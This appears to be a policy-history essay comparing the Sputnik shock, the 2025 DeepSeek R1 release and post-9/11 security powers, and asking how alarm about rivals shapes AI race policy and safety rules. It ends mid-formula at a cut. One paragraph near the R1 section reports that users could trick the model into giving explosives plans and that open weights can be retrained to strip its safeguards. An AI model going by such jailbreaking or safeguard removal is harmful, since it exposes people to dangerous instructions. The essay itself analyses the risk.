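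Arguments from 2025 that China was not racing may be going out of date. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes Chinese laboratory leaders talking openly in November about AI that improves itself, with the company Zhipu wanting its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Also in November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion", which fits poorly with the idea that China is rushing toward one.

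China's public plans do not rule out a secret project. But treating the lack of evidence as a sign of concealment would repeat Team B's mistake about submarines, and a project large enough to overtake the American laboratories would be hard to hide. It would need a very large number of advanced chips, and using rented foreign data centers would risk exposing it. Transformer points out that Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious national attempt at AGI would require. However, the government is already taking central control of where companies build data centers. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) explains this as part of an effort to make AI cheap enough to export. After a frightening incident, an analyst in Washington could easily mistake this central control for the start of a crash program.

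## The Sputnik shock of 1957

Sputnik is the best-known capability surprise. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, a 184-pound metal ball that sent out radio beeps. Both superpowers had promised satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research program that ran from July 1957 to December 1958, and most Americans had assumed that theirs would go up first. The rocket worried people more than the satellite did, because a rocket that could reach orbit could presumably also carry a nuclear warhead to Chicago. This inference helped create the fear of a missile gap.

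### A surprise that officials expected

The launch surprised the public but not the government. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2016) found that American intelligence agencies had estimated in December 1955 that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that they could do so by the end of that year. In May 1955 the National Security Council, the president's main forum on defense and foreign policy, had also predicted "considerable prestige and psychological benefits" for whichever country went first.

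President Eisenhower put the satellite's scientific purpose ahead of an early launch. In 1955 his administration chose the Navy's Vanguard, a new rocket that could not be ready before 1958, over a suitable rocket the Army already had. Keeping the project separate from the missile programs protected military secrets and avoided distracting the missile engineers. Eisenhower also wanted a scientific satellite to help establish "freedom of space", the principle that satellites may pass over any country, before the United States launched spy satellites.

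The choice is probably why the United States did not launch the first satellite. According to the 2024 book *Eisenhower for Our Time*, an Army rocket climbed to 682 miles in September 1956, high enough to release a satellite, but officials had told its designer, Wernher von Braun, not to put one on board. Four days after Sputnik, the deputy secretary of defense told Eisenhower that the Army could have reached orbit a year or more earlier.

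### From Sputnik to Explorer

Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat, immediately called the launch proof of growing Soviet superiority in missiles and blamed Eisenhower's cost-cutting. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, also saw an opportunity. According to the agency history *NASA's Origins & the Dawn of the Space Age*, one of his aides later recalled that Johnson began planning an investigation on the night of the launch. Johnson arranged to hold it in a subcommittee he chaired, which kept Symington, his rival for the 1960 Democratic nomination, from leading it.

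On 3 November the Soviets launched Sputnik 2, which weighed more than 1,100 pounds and carried a dog named Laika. According to Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race*, the American press's outcry over the first Sputnik persuaded the Soviets to go ahead with the second, which shows how public alarm can give a rival good reason to repeat the feat that caused it.

Four days later the National Security Council heard the findings of the Gaither panel, a group of outside experts first led by the lawyer H. Rowan Gaither. Eisenhower had appointed the panel in April to judge a $40 billion proposal for bomb shelters, but its recommendations went much further. *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (published by Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production in 1976) advised raising the planned first force of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600. The panel's most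 urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years, and better protection for civilians another $25 billion, when the whole defense budget was $38 billion a year. The panel warned that the threat might become critical in 1959 or early 1960, but complained of "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities.

The historian David Snead criticized the panel for not considering how likely the Soviets were to risk an attack. But its view of Soviet strength was close to the official one. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, wrote in a December 1957 memorandum that, with a few exceptions, he had told Johnson's subcommittee everything significant that the panel claimed about Soviet capabilities.

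Eisenhower told the National Security Council that it must "neither become panicked nor allow ourselves to be complacent", according to its record of the meeting (1957). He said a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole program regardless of its effect on the people. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that the United States would lose its European allies if it built shelters for Americans while Europeans had none. Eisenhower also wondered how long the findings would stay secret. The Washington Post published a summary in December, reporting that the panel saw the United States in the gravest danger in its history.

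Johnson's hearings opened on 25 November, the day Eisenhower suffered a mild stroke. On 6 December the Vanguard rocket carrying the satellite meant to answer Sputnik rose a few feet and exploded in front of the press, who called it "Kaputnik". The Army finally got its chance and put Explorer 1 into orbit on the night of 31 January 1958. By then Johnson had told Senate Democrats that whoever won the race into space would have "total control over the earth".

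### What Eisenhower could not say

At a press conference on 9 October, Eisenhower said that the satellite "does not raise my apprehensions, not one iota" (*The President's News Conference*). He declined to give his estimate of the Soviet missile program, saying only that nobody could judge a missile's usefulness in war without knowing its accuracy. Many listeners concluded that he was complacent or out of touch.

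Eisenhower's confidence came partly from the secret U-2 flights, which had found no sign that the Soviets were deploying their long-range missile. Allen Dulles proposed telling the public that the United States could photograph the Soviet Union from a great height, but Eisenhower would not put the flights at risk. He also hid his interest in spy satellites. When a reporter asked whether satellites would be important for watching other countries, he answered, "Not at this time, no." The day before, he had asked his officials about a reconnaissance satellite, after hearing that the Soviets had done the United States "a good turn" by flying Sputnik over other countries without provoking a protest.

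The secret evidence was too weak for one honest speech to have ended the panic. Documents collected by the Eisenhower Foundation show that in 1959, even with the U-2s, American intelligence still lacked reliable information about where the Soviets were making and deploying missiles. A senator could have asked about the places that the planes had missed. Some of the secret information was also worrying. After the council meeting of 7 November, the panel's director, Robert Sprague, told Eisenhower privately that on one recent day, few American bombers could have taken off in time to escape a surprise attack.

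On 21 October, the magazine *Aviation Week* made matters worse by revealing that American radar stations in Turkey had tracked Soviet missile tests for two years. The disclosure showed that the government had been watching, but it infuriated the magazine's editor, according to Wilkinson's *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space*, because the administration had known about Soviet progress and had apparently done little. Openness about American missiles might have worked better. Clifford Furnas, a former assistant secretary of defense, told a House subcommittee that people would have had more confidence in their own program if officials had told them more about it.

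### Who was alarmed

Polls from the first weeks after the launch show a fairly calm public. The social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed them at an October 1958 seminar, recorded in *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958). In one national firm's sample, 13% believed that the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36% that it was behind but would catch up, and 46% that it was at least level. A Minnesota newspaper found that 65% thought the country could launch a satellite within 30 days. Half of a Gallup sample in Washington and Chicago did not think Sputnik had damaged American prestige. An Associated Press reporter in Sheboygan, Wisconsin, met mostly with grins and jokes. Some of this calm came from ignorance, since six months before the launch half the public had never heard of an earth satellite.

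Michael concluded that any trauma had occurred in Washington, where officials judged public feeling by the amount of news coverage. Eisenhower seems to have made the same mistake. On 7 November he told the National Security Council that, according to information he had just received, fear had spread throughout the population.

Historians disagree about what caused the crisis. Robert Divine thinks that events proved Eisenhower right to resist hasty measures, but that he failed a crucial test of leadership by not convincing Americans that all was well. Yanek Mieczkowski argues that most Americans never panicked. He says politicians and journalists generated the crisis, some sincerely and others because they saw that the president was vulnerable, while scientists and the defense industry saw a chance for more money. Walter McDougall puts more weight on ignorance. He writes that the press taught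 the public like "a rookie professor" who stays one chapter ahead in the textbook, and that reporters missed the real connections between satellites and missiles.

The polls support Mieczkowski's view. Most of them date from before the Vanguard explosion and the Gaither leak, but the pollster Claude Robinson added data gathered after Explorer and still found that most people were not especially concerned. Eisenhower's approval rating fell from 79% in January 1957 to 57% in November, but the country was also bitterly divided over school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas, and the economy was weakening. Robinson thought Sputnik had not lowered the rating further. Divine's criticism still holds in a narrower form, because Eisenhower failed to convince Congress and the press. Foreign opinion was also a problem. On 17 October the United States Information Agency reported in *World Opinion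 and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) that allies feared a shift in the military balance and that American prestige had suffered a severe blow.

The armed services also had reasons to keep the alarm going. The Air Force set up a "Directorate of Astronautics", but the Defense Department made the service withdraw it within a week. Army officials replied that "he who controls the land will control the space above it". In securitization terms, the audience that mattered was Congress, which controlled the money and could be persuaded even while people in Sheboygan were still making jokes.

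### What the alarm paid for

In mid-October the administration was not planning a "dollars-be-damned" missile program or anything like the Manhattan Project, according to Time's *The Race to Come*. Within a year it had agreed to many new measures.

| Measure | Date | What it involved | Sputnik's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House science adviser | November 1957 | James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Caused it |
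| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | February 1958 | One Pentagon agency for all military space work | Caused it |
| Extra defense spending | 1958 | About $2 billion | Sped up existing missile programs |
| National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) | Law signed 29 July 1958 | A civilian agency, built on an aviation research body that spent about $100 million a year | Caused its creation |
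| National Defense Education Act | Signed 2 September 1958 | Student loans and aid for teaching science, mathematics and languages; Eisenhower's plan would have cost $1.6 billion over four years | Sped up an existing plan and helped it pass |
| National Science Foundation | Budget for 1959 | A rise from about $40 million to $134 million | Sped up an existing agency's growth |

The sorting in the last column involves some judgment. DocsTeach's *Memorandum of Conference with President Eisenhower on October 8, 1957* presents the education act as a result of the competition that followed Sputnik. But Marion Folsom, the secretary responsible for education, recalled that he and Eisenhower had decided before the launch to concentrate on science and mathematics, because Congress seemed unlikely to pay for new classrooms. Sputnik probably turned a modest proposal into one that few members of Congress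 dared to oppose. Missiles were a priority before Sputnik, and annual spending on them had risen from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957. NASA would have stayed much smaller without later shocks. Its budget reached $5.9 billion in 1966 mainly because of the Moon program, which President Kennedy proposed in 1961 after the Soviets put the first person into orbit.

The United States might not have created a separate civilian space agency. In February 1958 Eisenhower wanted to leave space with the Defense Department, telling Republican leaders, "I don't think we have an enemy on the moon!" Some senators preferred to give it to the Atomic Energy Commission. Killian and his fellow science advisers persuaded Eisenhower to accept a separate civilian agency. By March, an office that the crisis had created in November was steering the response. NASA's civilian character was partly for show,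 because secret work on spy satellites continued alongside it. Still, most of the money that followed paid for exploration and research, not weapons in orbit.

Eisenhower's restraint on missiles did not last. He conceded about $2 billion, although the Gaither panel had wanted $3 billion to $5 billion a year. The 1976 congressional committee judged that his administration did not adopt the panel's program but that Kennedy's obtained money for many parts of it. It thought the result was "a dynamic arms competition" rather than stability.

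### The Outer Space Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union later agreed on some limits. In January 1967, while both were trying to land people on the Moon, they and Britain opened the Outer Space Treaty for signature. Its members promise not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon. They may not claim territory in space, and they accept responsibility for what their private companies do there.

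In 1957 newspaper readers had written letters about satellites armed with atomic warheads, so the treaty addressed one of the main fears of that autumn. Both sides also gave up fairly little. Missiles that cross space on their way to a target remain legal, and a warhead in a silo was easier to maintain and aim than one in orbit. As Wilkinson notes, the treaty allows other military uses, and the Soviet space station Salyut 3 apparently carried a cannon in 1974.

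The agreement took more than nine years, although the United States was already calling for international control of "outer space missiles" when Sputnik flew, and in the months afterward the retired general James Gavin wanted a space program under the United Nations. Rivals can evidently agree to ban the application they fear most while they keep competing, but the shock itself did not produce that agreement. If advanced AI arrives within a few years, a similar delay would be too long.

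### What an AI event would need to have in common

Sputnik was hard to dispute because anyone with a suitable radio could hear it, whereas specialists can argue for weeks about what a new AI model's test scores mean. It was also evidence of a weapon that people already feared, and the connection between satellite and missile was simple enough to explain in a headline. To cause a similar shock, an AI release would need an equally simple link to military power, such as a public demonstration that a rival's system could break into well-defended networks. It would also have to contradict a belief that the United States was comfortably ahead. That belief is weaker now than it was in 1957, because Americans have heard for years that China is close behind.

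For an AI incident to have a similar effect, people must also be ready to use it. Symington, Johnson and the Army had their arguments prepared, and American AI companies and their critics in Congress are at least as well prepared today. Hatz describes work in which the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart concludes from the space race that prestige may matter as much as military strength, and suggests that this may also apply to the United States and China.

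The comparison is weakest on how much direct control the government has over the technology. In 1957 the government owned the satellite project and could order the Army to prepare a second rocket. Today private companies build the leading AI models and already spend enormous sums, so a frightened government might find it quicker to loosen safety rules or offer military contracts than to found a civilian agency or pay for science teachers. It might then get the acceleration of 1958 without much of the lasting public benefit.

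Haste was also safer in 1957. When Vanguard exploded, it destroyed a rocket and embarrassed President Eisenhower. If a laboratory rushed to release an AI system that its staff could not control, the system could harm people far away, including those in the rival country.

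## The DeepSeek release of January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the White House, the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. A week later American technology shares fell sharply, and prominent people were comparing the release to Sputnik. R1 had harmed nobody, so the case shows that a rival's success can cause alarm without an incident.

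### What DeepSeek released

Both o1 and R1 are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI kept its method private, while DeepSeek described R1's training in a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and published the model's weights under a license that lets anyone use and adapt them.

DeepSeek's engineers started from V3, a general model they had released in December. They gave it problems whose answers a program could check and had it write 16 attempts at each one. Training made the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones, without any human examples of good reasoning. On the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for high school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This early version's writing was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English, so the engineers added worked examples and further training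 to produce R1.

R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest, against 79.2% for o1 and 9.3% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main general model. R1 did worse than o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and much worse at recalling facts (30.1% to 47%). OpenAI had also announced a stronger model, o3, in December. DeepSeek had come within months of the best American models without catching up. Its prices were more startling than its scores. OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens (word fragments) of o1's output, while DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1's.

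### The $5.6 million

The $5.576 million cost figure that newspapers repeated came from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which DeepSeek published about a month before R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which DeepSeek priced at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The GPUs were H800s, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. Nearly all of the hours went to a single run that used 2,048 chips for less than two months.

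DeepSeek wrote in the same passage that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. At $30,000 each, a rough guess at the price, 2,048 chips would have cost about $61 million. V3 was also just the starting point for R1. In a later version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek put the cost of the additional training at $294,000, assuming the same rent for chips.

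Many people compared this figure with much broader estimates of American spending. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats a claim that V3 cost one-fiftieth as much as comparable models. A fairer comparison counts the same thing for both models. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better than V3, took 30.84 million hours on better chips, about eleven times as many as V3. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) found that standard formulas relating computing to model size and training data predict about 2.5 million hours for V3. That is close to what DeepSeek reported, so the figure was plausible, and the saving, though large, was consistent with the known rules of training. DeepSeek's caveat dropped out of the public debate, much as the condition attached to the 1958 estimate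 of 500 Soviet missiles had.

It is also unclear how much of the achievement was DeepSeek's own. The company acknowledged that web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied adding any on purpose. In September 2026 three American security agencies alleged that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). If the allegation is true, Americans who took R1 as a measure of what China could do alone overestimated China.

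### The reaction

The V3 report had been public for a month before most investors paid attention. On Sunday, 26 January, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". By Monday DeepSeek's app was the top free app in Apple's US App Store. Nvidia's shares fell 17% that day, cutting the company's value by about $590 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company in stock market history. The shares had recovered by the summer.

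Trump said on Monday that the release should be "a wake-up call for our industries", though he also welcomed the prospect of getting the same results for less money. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, soon used both phrases on the Senate floor, as Liu and Widder (2026) recount in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*.

Investors sold Nvidia shares because they thought AI might need fewer chips than expected, in which case American companies were spending too much. Politicians, by contrast, concluded that Americans had to try harder.

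### What changed in Washington

Much of what the American government did next was already under way.

| Measure | Date | DeepSeek's part |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of President Biden's AI order, and a new order calling for an AI Action Plan | 20 and 23 January 2025 | None that is visible; the Republican platform had promised the repeal in 2024 |
| Bans on government devices | From January 2025 | Caused them |
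| Senator Josh Hawley's bill to cut AI ties with China | 29 January 2025 | Probably prompted it |
| Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris | 11 February 2025 | Little; France had planned the summit, and the speech followed Trump's January orders |
| License requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | April 2025, eased in July | Added pressure; Biden's officials had already considered it |
| AI Action Plan | 23 July 2025 | Probably shaped parts of a plan Trump had already ordered |
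| Genesis Mission | 24 November 2025 | Little; the Energy Department had proposed a similar program in 2024 |

Device bans were the clearest effect of the release. The Navy told its personnel within days not to use DeepSeek, and Texas banned it from state devices on 31 January. A Senate bill, listed in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, would have required officials to write rules for removing it within 60 days. Broader federal restrictions came much later. In December 2025 Congress restricted DeepSeek on intelligence agencies' national-security systems, and a Department of Homeland Security order dated 24 July 2026 told civilian agencies to remove it.

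The Department of Homeland Security issued its order banning DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies almost three months before Chen (2026) reported it in October, in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*. The report came a couple of days after DeepSeek released a new model, which made the ban look like a reaction to that model. The order used a 2018 law on risky suppliers that the government first applied in 2025 (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025).

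The order also covers products that other companies have built on DeepSeek's models. The department mainly argues that Chinese authorities could obtain data that users send to servers in China, but an agency can run R1 on its own computers without sending anything there. Only the department's other concern, that the models themselves "may contain malware", clearly applies in that case.

Hawley's bill went much further. It would have banned importing AI technology from China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison, and some lawyers thought it could apply to people who downloaded R1. It did not pass that year.

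The United States both tightened and loosened its chip export controls in 2025. A week before R1 appeared, the Biden administration published a rule limiting how many advanced chips most countries could buy. In April, Trump restricted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in May he withdrew Biden's rule. He allowed H20 sales again in July, and in December he agreed to let China buy the more powerful H200.

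DeepSeek's release supported both sides of this argument. The company had built a strong model with weakened chips, so export controls evidently could not stop China. Some analysts even thought that the shortage of chips had made Chinese engineers more efficient. But DeepSeek's chief executive had said that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. The most natural reading of both facts is that controls can slow a company down without stopping it.

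DeepSeek influenced the contents of the AI Action Plan more than the decision to write one. The plan encouraged American companies to release open-weight models and told officials to test Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda. Genesis, an Energy Department program to apply AI to science, has a weaker connection to DeepSeek. Trump's order compared Genesis with the Manhattan Project, echoing the 2024 call for an AI project of that kind, but provided no new money.

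### Race talk as an argument against safety rules

On 27 January David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that R1 showed Trump was right to repeal Biden's order, which Sacks believed had held back American companies while China imposed no such limits on its own. But Trump had signed the repeal on the day R1 came out, so the release can only have served as a justification afterward. Sacks was also wrong about China, which regulated AI more than the United States did. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, including security assessments before some public releases (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

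Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief that a country should drop safety rules until it has won the AI race "Regulation Sacrifice". American companies encouraged this belief. In March 2025, OpenAI told the government that China was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and asked for relief from state laws. Google also wanted federal law to override state laws. Abiri argues that the belief depends on three doubtful assumptions.

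One assumption is that a lead would last. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This is good evidence against a permanent victory. But American models were still a few months ahead in late 2026, so a short lead can persist as long as the leader keeps improving. Someone who values a lead of a few months might conclude that speed matters even more.

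Another assumption is that safety rules slow companies down a lot. Abiri's evidence against it is weaker. Firms that tested products under the supervision of Britain's financial regulator later attracted much more investment, but the regulator had chosen those firms. The American drug regulator cut its median review time from 26.6 months to 9.9 after a 1992 law let it charge companies fees. That suggests that well-funded regulators work faster, but it does not show that review causes no delay. Abiri also notes that China's rules delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. This disproves the idea that Chinese AI is unregulated, but it also shows that rules can cause delays about as long as the American lead.

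The last assumption is that racing without rules makes a country safer. Abiri objects that rivals gain the same dangerous abilities within months, while weaker oversight leaves everyone exposed to cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and AI that nobody controls. This is the strongest part of the argument, and DeepSeek illustrates it well because the weights of R1 were available to American criminals as well as Chinese companies.

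Khlaaf and West (2025) make a related argument about military AI in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They point out that Chauncey Starr, an engineer from the Manhattan Project, worked out limits on acceptable risk during a real nuclear arms race. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people, with a design target of 0.1. Khlaaf and West think AI companies now use a supposed race to avoid standards of this kind. The comparison makes the nuclear era look a little too careful, because Starr's limits were for civilian power. The weapons plants were far more careless, and in 1949 the Hanford plant in Washington deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air.

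It is harder to tell how much race talk weakened the rules. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, and in September California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans. Race talk succeeded where the president could act alone, but Trump had already promised to deregulate and might have done so anyway. It was less successful in Congress, where state governments and child-safety groups also had influence.

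### The case for racing

The race view has substantive arguments behind it. Siskind (2026), in *China's Sputnik moment*, calls a Chinese-trained AI model today's Sputnik because it comes from an adversary that does not share American freedoms or laws. Such a model can expose users around the world to its makers' censorship, and cheap open weights spread quickly. The military argument is that if AI transforms intelligence and cyberwarfare, a clearly stronger United States could deter attacks without fighting, while a weaker one might have to accept China's terms.

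Chinese leaders also talk about competition. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. In 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen described AI in the party newspaper *People's Daily* as a strategic height over which major powers compete. These statements count against Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, which Rendall and colleagues quote, that the story of a race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". But a country can want strong AI industries without trying to build superintelligence first, so the statements do not refute his view.

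Staying ahead of China does not require weaker safety rules. A government could restrict chip exports, protect model weights from theft and still test its own companies' models. From the summer of 2025, the Trump administration instead allowed companies to sell China better chips and opposed state regulation of AI. This suggests that officials and companies often cited the race to justify policies they wanted for other reasons.

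### Next to Sputnik

R1 resembled Sputnik most in the kind of surprise it caused, because in both cases specialists had seen the evidence beforehand and the public had not. DeepSeek had already released a preview of its reasoning model in November 2024.

Unlike Sputnik, which the Soviet state built, R1 came from DeepSeek, a company that grew out of the private hedge fund High-Flyer. No public evidence suggests that Beijing ordered the model. Americans could also download and test R1, whereas they had no such access to Soviet rockets.

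The release's military significance was also much less obvious than that of a rocket able to reach orbit. R1 solved mathematics problems. A reasoning model can help with military planning or hacking, but the release demonstrated no weapon.

Public programs differed just as much. After R1, the federal government created nothing on the scale of NASA or the National Defense Education Act of 1958. The large spending was private, and companies had planned much of it before the market fell. Microsoft had announced $80 billion for data centers on 3 January, and OpenAI and its partners presented a $500 billion plan called Stargate at the White House on 21 January.

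### How Beijing treated DeepSeek

The Chinese government embraced DeepSeek after it succeeded. On the day of R1's release, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang, and in February Xi invited Liang to a gathering of leading entrepreneurs. Local governments and state companies hurried to install DeepSeek's models. That spring, the press reported that some of the company's staff faced limits on foreign travel. In August the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that technical failures had delayed the model. The private company had become more like a national asset, and American alarm probably made it more valuable to Beijing.

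In public, China rejected the comparison with the 1957 Sputnik launch. People's Daily's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) attributed the comparison to a "Cold War mentality", but the same passage listed AI and hypersonic systems among China's technological breakthroughs. When Washington announced the order to civilian agencies, the Foreign Ministry accused it of stretching the idea of national security too far. Global Times' *Washington issues penalty tickets in vain while staring at DeepSeek’s taillights* (2026) mocked the Americans for falling behind, which implies that there is a race.

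### A surprise with no victims

The release caused no harm, so the reaction depended almost entirely on how strong people thought China was. Many formed that opinion within a week, from a cost figure they had misread. Even so, the United States did not begin a crash program. The release seems to have helped mainly people who were already promoting a policy, whether fewer rules, tighter chip controls or a ban on Chinese software. A second surprise with a clearer military use might provoke a stronger reaction.

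R1 did pose a hazard that the United States and China shared. In the later version of its paper, DeepSeek warned that users could trick the model into producing plans for making explosives, that its reasoning made such plans more workable, and that anyone could retrain the public weights to remove the safeguards. American open-weight models have the same weakness. After an accident, investigators would have had to explain this weakness to the public, but in January 2025 most politicians were asking how a Chinese company had done so well for so little money.

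## Emergency security powers after 11 September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, while Sputnik and DeepSeek's R1 harmed no one. The US government reacted faster and went further than it had after Sputnik in 1957 or would after R1 in 2025. Because the attackers belonged to al-Qaeda, a terrorist network, there was no rival government to speed up in response, so the case is a poor guide to races between states. It is more useful for showing how quickly a frightened government takes new powers and what happens to those powers once the fear has passed.

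### Forty-five days

On 14 September Congress authorized the president to use force against anyone he determined had planned or aided the attacks. Only one member voted no. The Authorization for Use of Military Force names no country and has no end date. Four presidents have relied on it, including for strikes on the Islamic State, a group that did not exist under that name in 2001. In October President Bush secretly ordered the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, to collect the contents of some international calls and emails and the records of many more. On 26 October, 45 days after the attacks, the Patriot Act became law and widened the government's powers to search and wiretap.

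| Measure | Adopted | What existed before the attacks | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization for Use of Military Force | September 2001 | No draft | Still in force |
| Secret NSA collection | October 2001 | A narrower NSA request, which Justice Department lawyers refused in 1999 | Moved under court orders between 2004 and 2007 |
| Patriot Act | October 2001 | Powers that Congress had declined to grant in the 1990s | Mostly permanent; some powers lapsed in 2020 |
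| Department of Homeland Security | November 2002 | A federal commission's proposal from early 2001 | Still operating |

Legislators can move this fast only if most of the text already exists. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the Clinton administration asked for broader wiretapping powers, but Congress took most of them out of the resulting law. According to History News Network's *The Patriot Act Wasn't Given Real Scrutiny* (2005), a letter from a law professor, many observers in 2001 described the Patriot Act as a collection of such rejected proposals. The professor added that most House Democrats got a copy only shortly before the vote. *The Making of the USA PATRIOT Act I* likewise describes a bill that the administration rushed through Congress without the usual procedure.

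Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, almost three years before the 9/11 Commission published its official report on the attacks in July 2004. The Act therefore had to draw on powers that agencies already wanted. The attacks had not resolved the old civil liberties objections to those powers, but few members of Congress wanted to keep raising them.

Some of the old proposals were good. The Patriot Act relaxed rules that had discouraged intelligence officers and criminal investigators from sharing information, and the 9/11 Commission later blamed poor sharing for missed chances to stop the attacks. Congress also set some of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005.

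### The secret program

Much of what the public knows about the NSA's collection of telephone records comes from the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency. The records listed the numbers on each call, its time and its length, but not what anyone said. President Bush renewed his surveillance order every 30 to 60 days until 2007, each time finding that an extraordinary emergency still existed. Inspectors general concluded in 2009 that the program had turned into "a permanent surveillance tool". The audience that had to accept the emergency was only a few members of Congress and the presiding judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves spying inside the United States and normally hears only the government's side.

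In December 2005 the New York Times revealed another part of the NSA's activities, and the phone companies began to worry about handing over records without a court order. Government lawyers looked for a law that would cover the collection and settled on Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Before 2001 the FBI could use this power to get records from only four kinds of business, such as vehicle rental firms, and needed specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign agent. Section 215 extended it to "any tangible things" from anyone and dropped that requirement.

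Section 215 was one of the powers with an expiry date, and Congress was debating its renewal in those same months. The public debate could not mention the phone records, because their collection was secret. *The Patriot Act and the Surveillance Society* says the whole debate took place "in virtually complete darkness". Congress renewed the power in March 2006 and added a safeguard requiring the records to be relevant to an authorized investigation. Two months later the government told the court that *all* the phone records were relevant, because the NSA's analysis worked only if it had them in bulk. A judge agreed without writing an opinion. The court first explained its reasoning in August 2013, two months after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed the program.

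Oversight of the secret program came even later than its legal basis. The 9/11 Commission recommended a civil liberties board in 2004, but the resulting Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) had no members from early 2008 until August 2012. Its chairman took office about a week before Snowden's first disclosure.

### What the phone records were worth

After the disclosure, intelligence agencies listed 54 counterterrorism successes to which their programs had contributed. Twelve involved the phone records, and PCLOB examined each of those with access to classified material. It did not find "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In the much-cited case of a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, the NSA found the plotter by reading emails to an al-Qaeda courier. The phone records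 later supplied a number for an accomplice whom the FBI already knew about.

The best example of a result from the NSA's bulk phone records program was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man whose number the agency linked to a Somali terrorist group in 2007. He had sent the group money but was not planning an attack. The FBI had investigated him before, and his number was already connected to open cases. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board voted three to two to recommend ending the program.

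The two dissenters, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought this was the wrong way to measure a precaution. Brand argued that the database's main benefit was that it would be available when needed, and that its full value might not appear until the next large plot. She cited the FBI director's testimony that such records would have offered an "opportunity" to prevent the 2001 attacks. Cook valued the ability to rule out suspects quickly and the "peace of mind" this gave. Both warned that the public would blame the agencies for holding back if another attack succeeded.

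Brand has a point, since a power that has not been needed for seven years may still be useful. But an argument that relies wholly on a future emergency would justify keeping almost any power forever. In the *Statement of David Medine* (2014), PCLOB's chairman reminded Congress that the 9/11 Commission had put the burden on the executive to show that a power "actually materially enhances security". The board's standard could be met. In July 2014 the board judged another program, which targets foreigners abroad under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, to be an effective tool against terrorism, according to E Pluribus Unum's *PCLOB issues report on U.S. government surveillance under Section 702 of FISA*.

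### What the money bought

The most careful attempt to judge the spending is by Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*. They estimate that the United States spent about $25 billion a year on domestic counterterrorism before the attacks and $75 billion a year more afterward. That leaves out another $60 billion or so in costs to businesses and in things like time spent in airport lines. Since nobody knows how many attacks the money prevented, they work backward to find how many it would have had to prevent. If security costs C a year, an attack would cause losses L, and the security reduces the risk by a fraction R, the spending breaks even when the number of attacks a year in the absence of security is

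N = C / (L × R)

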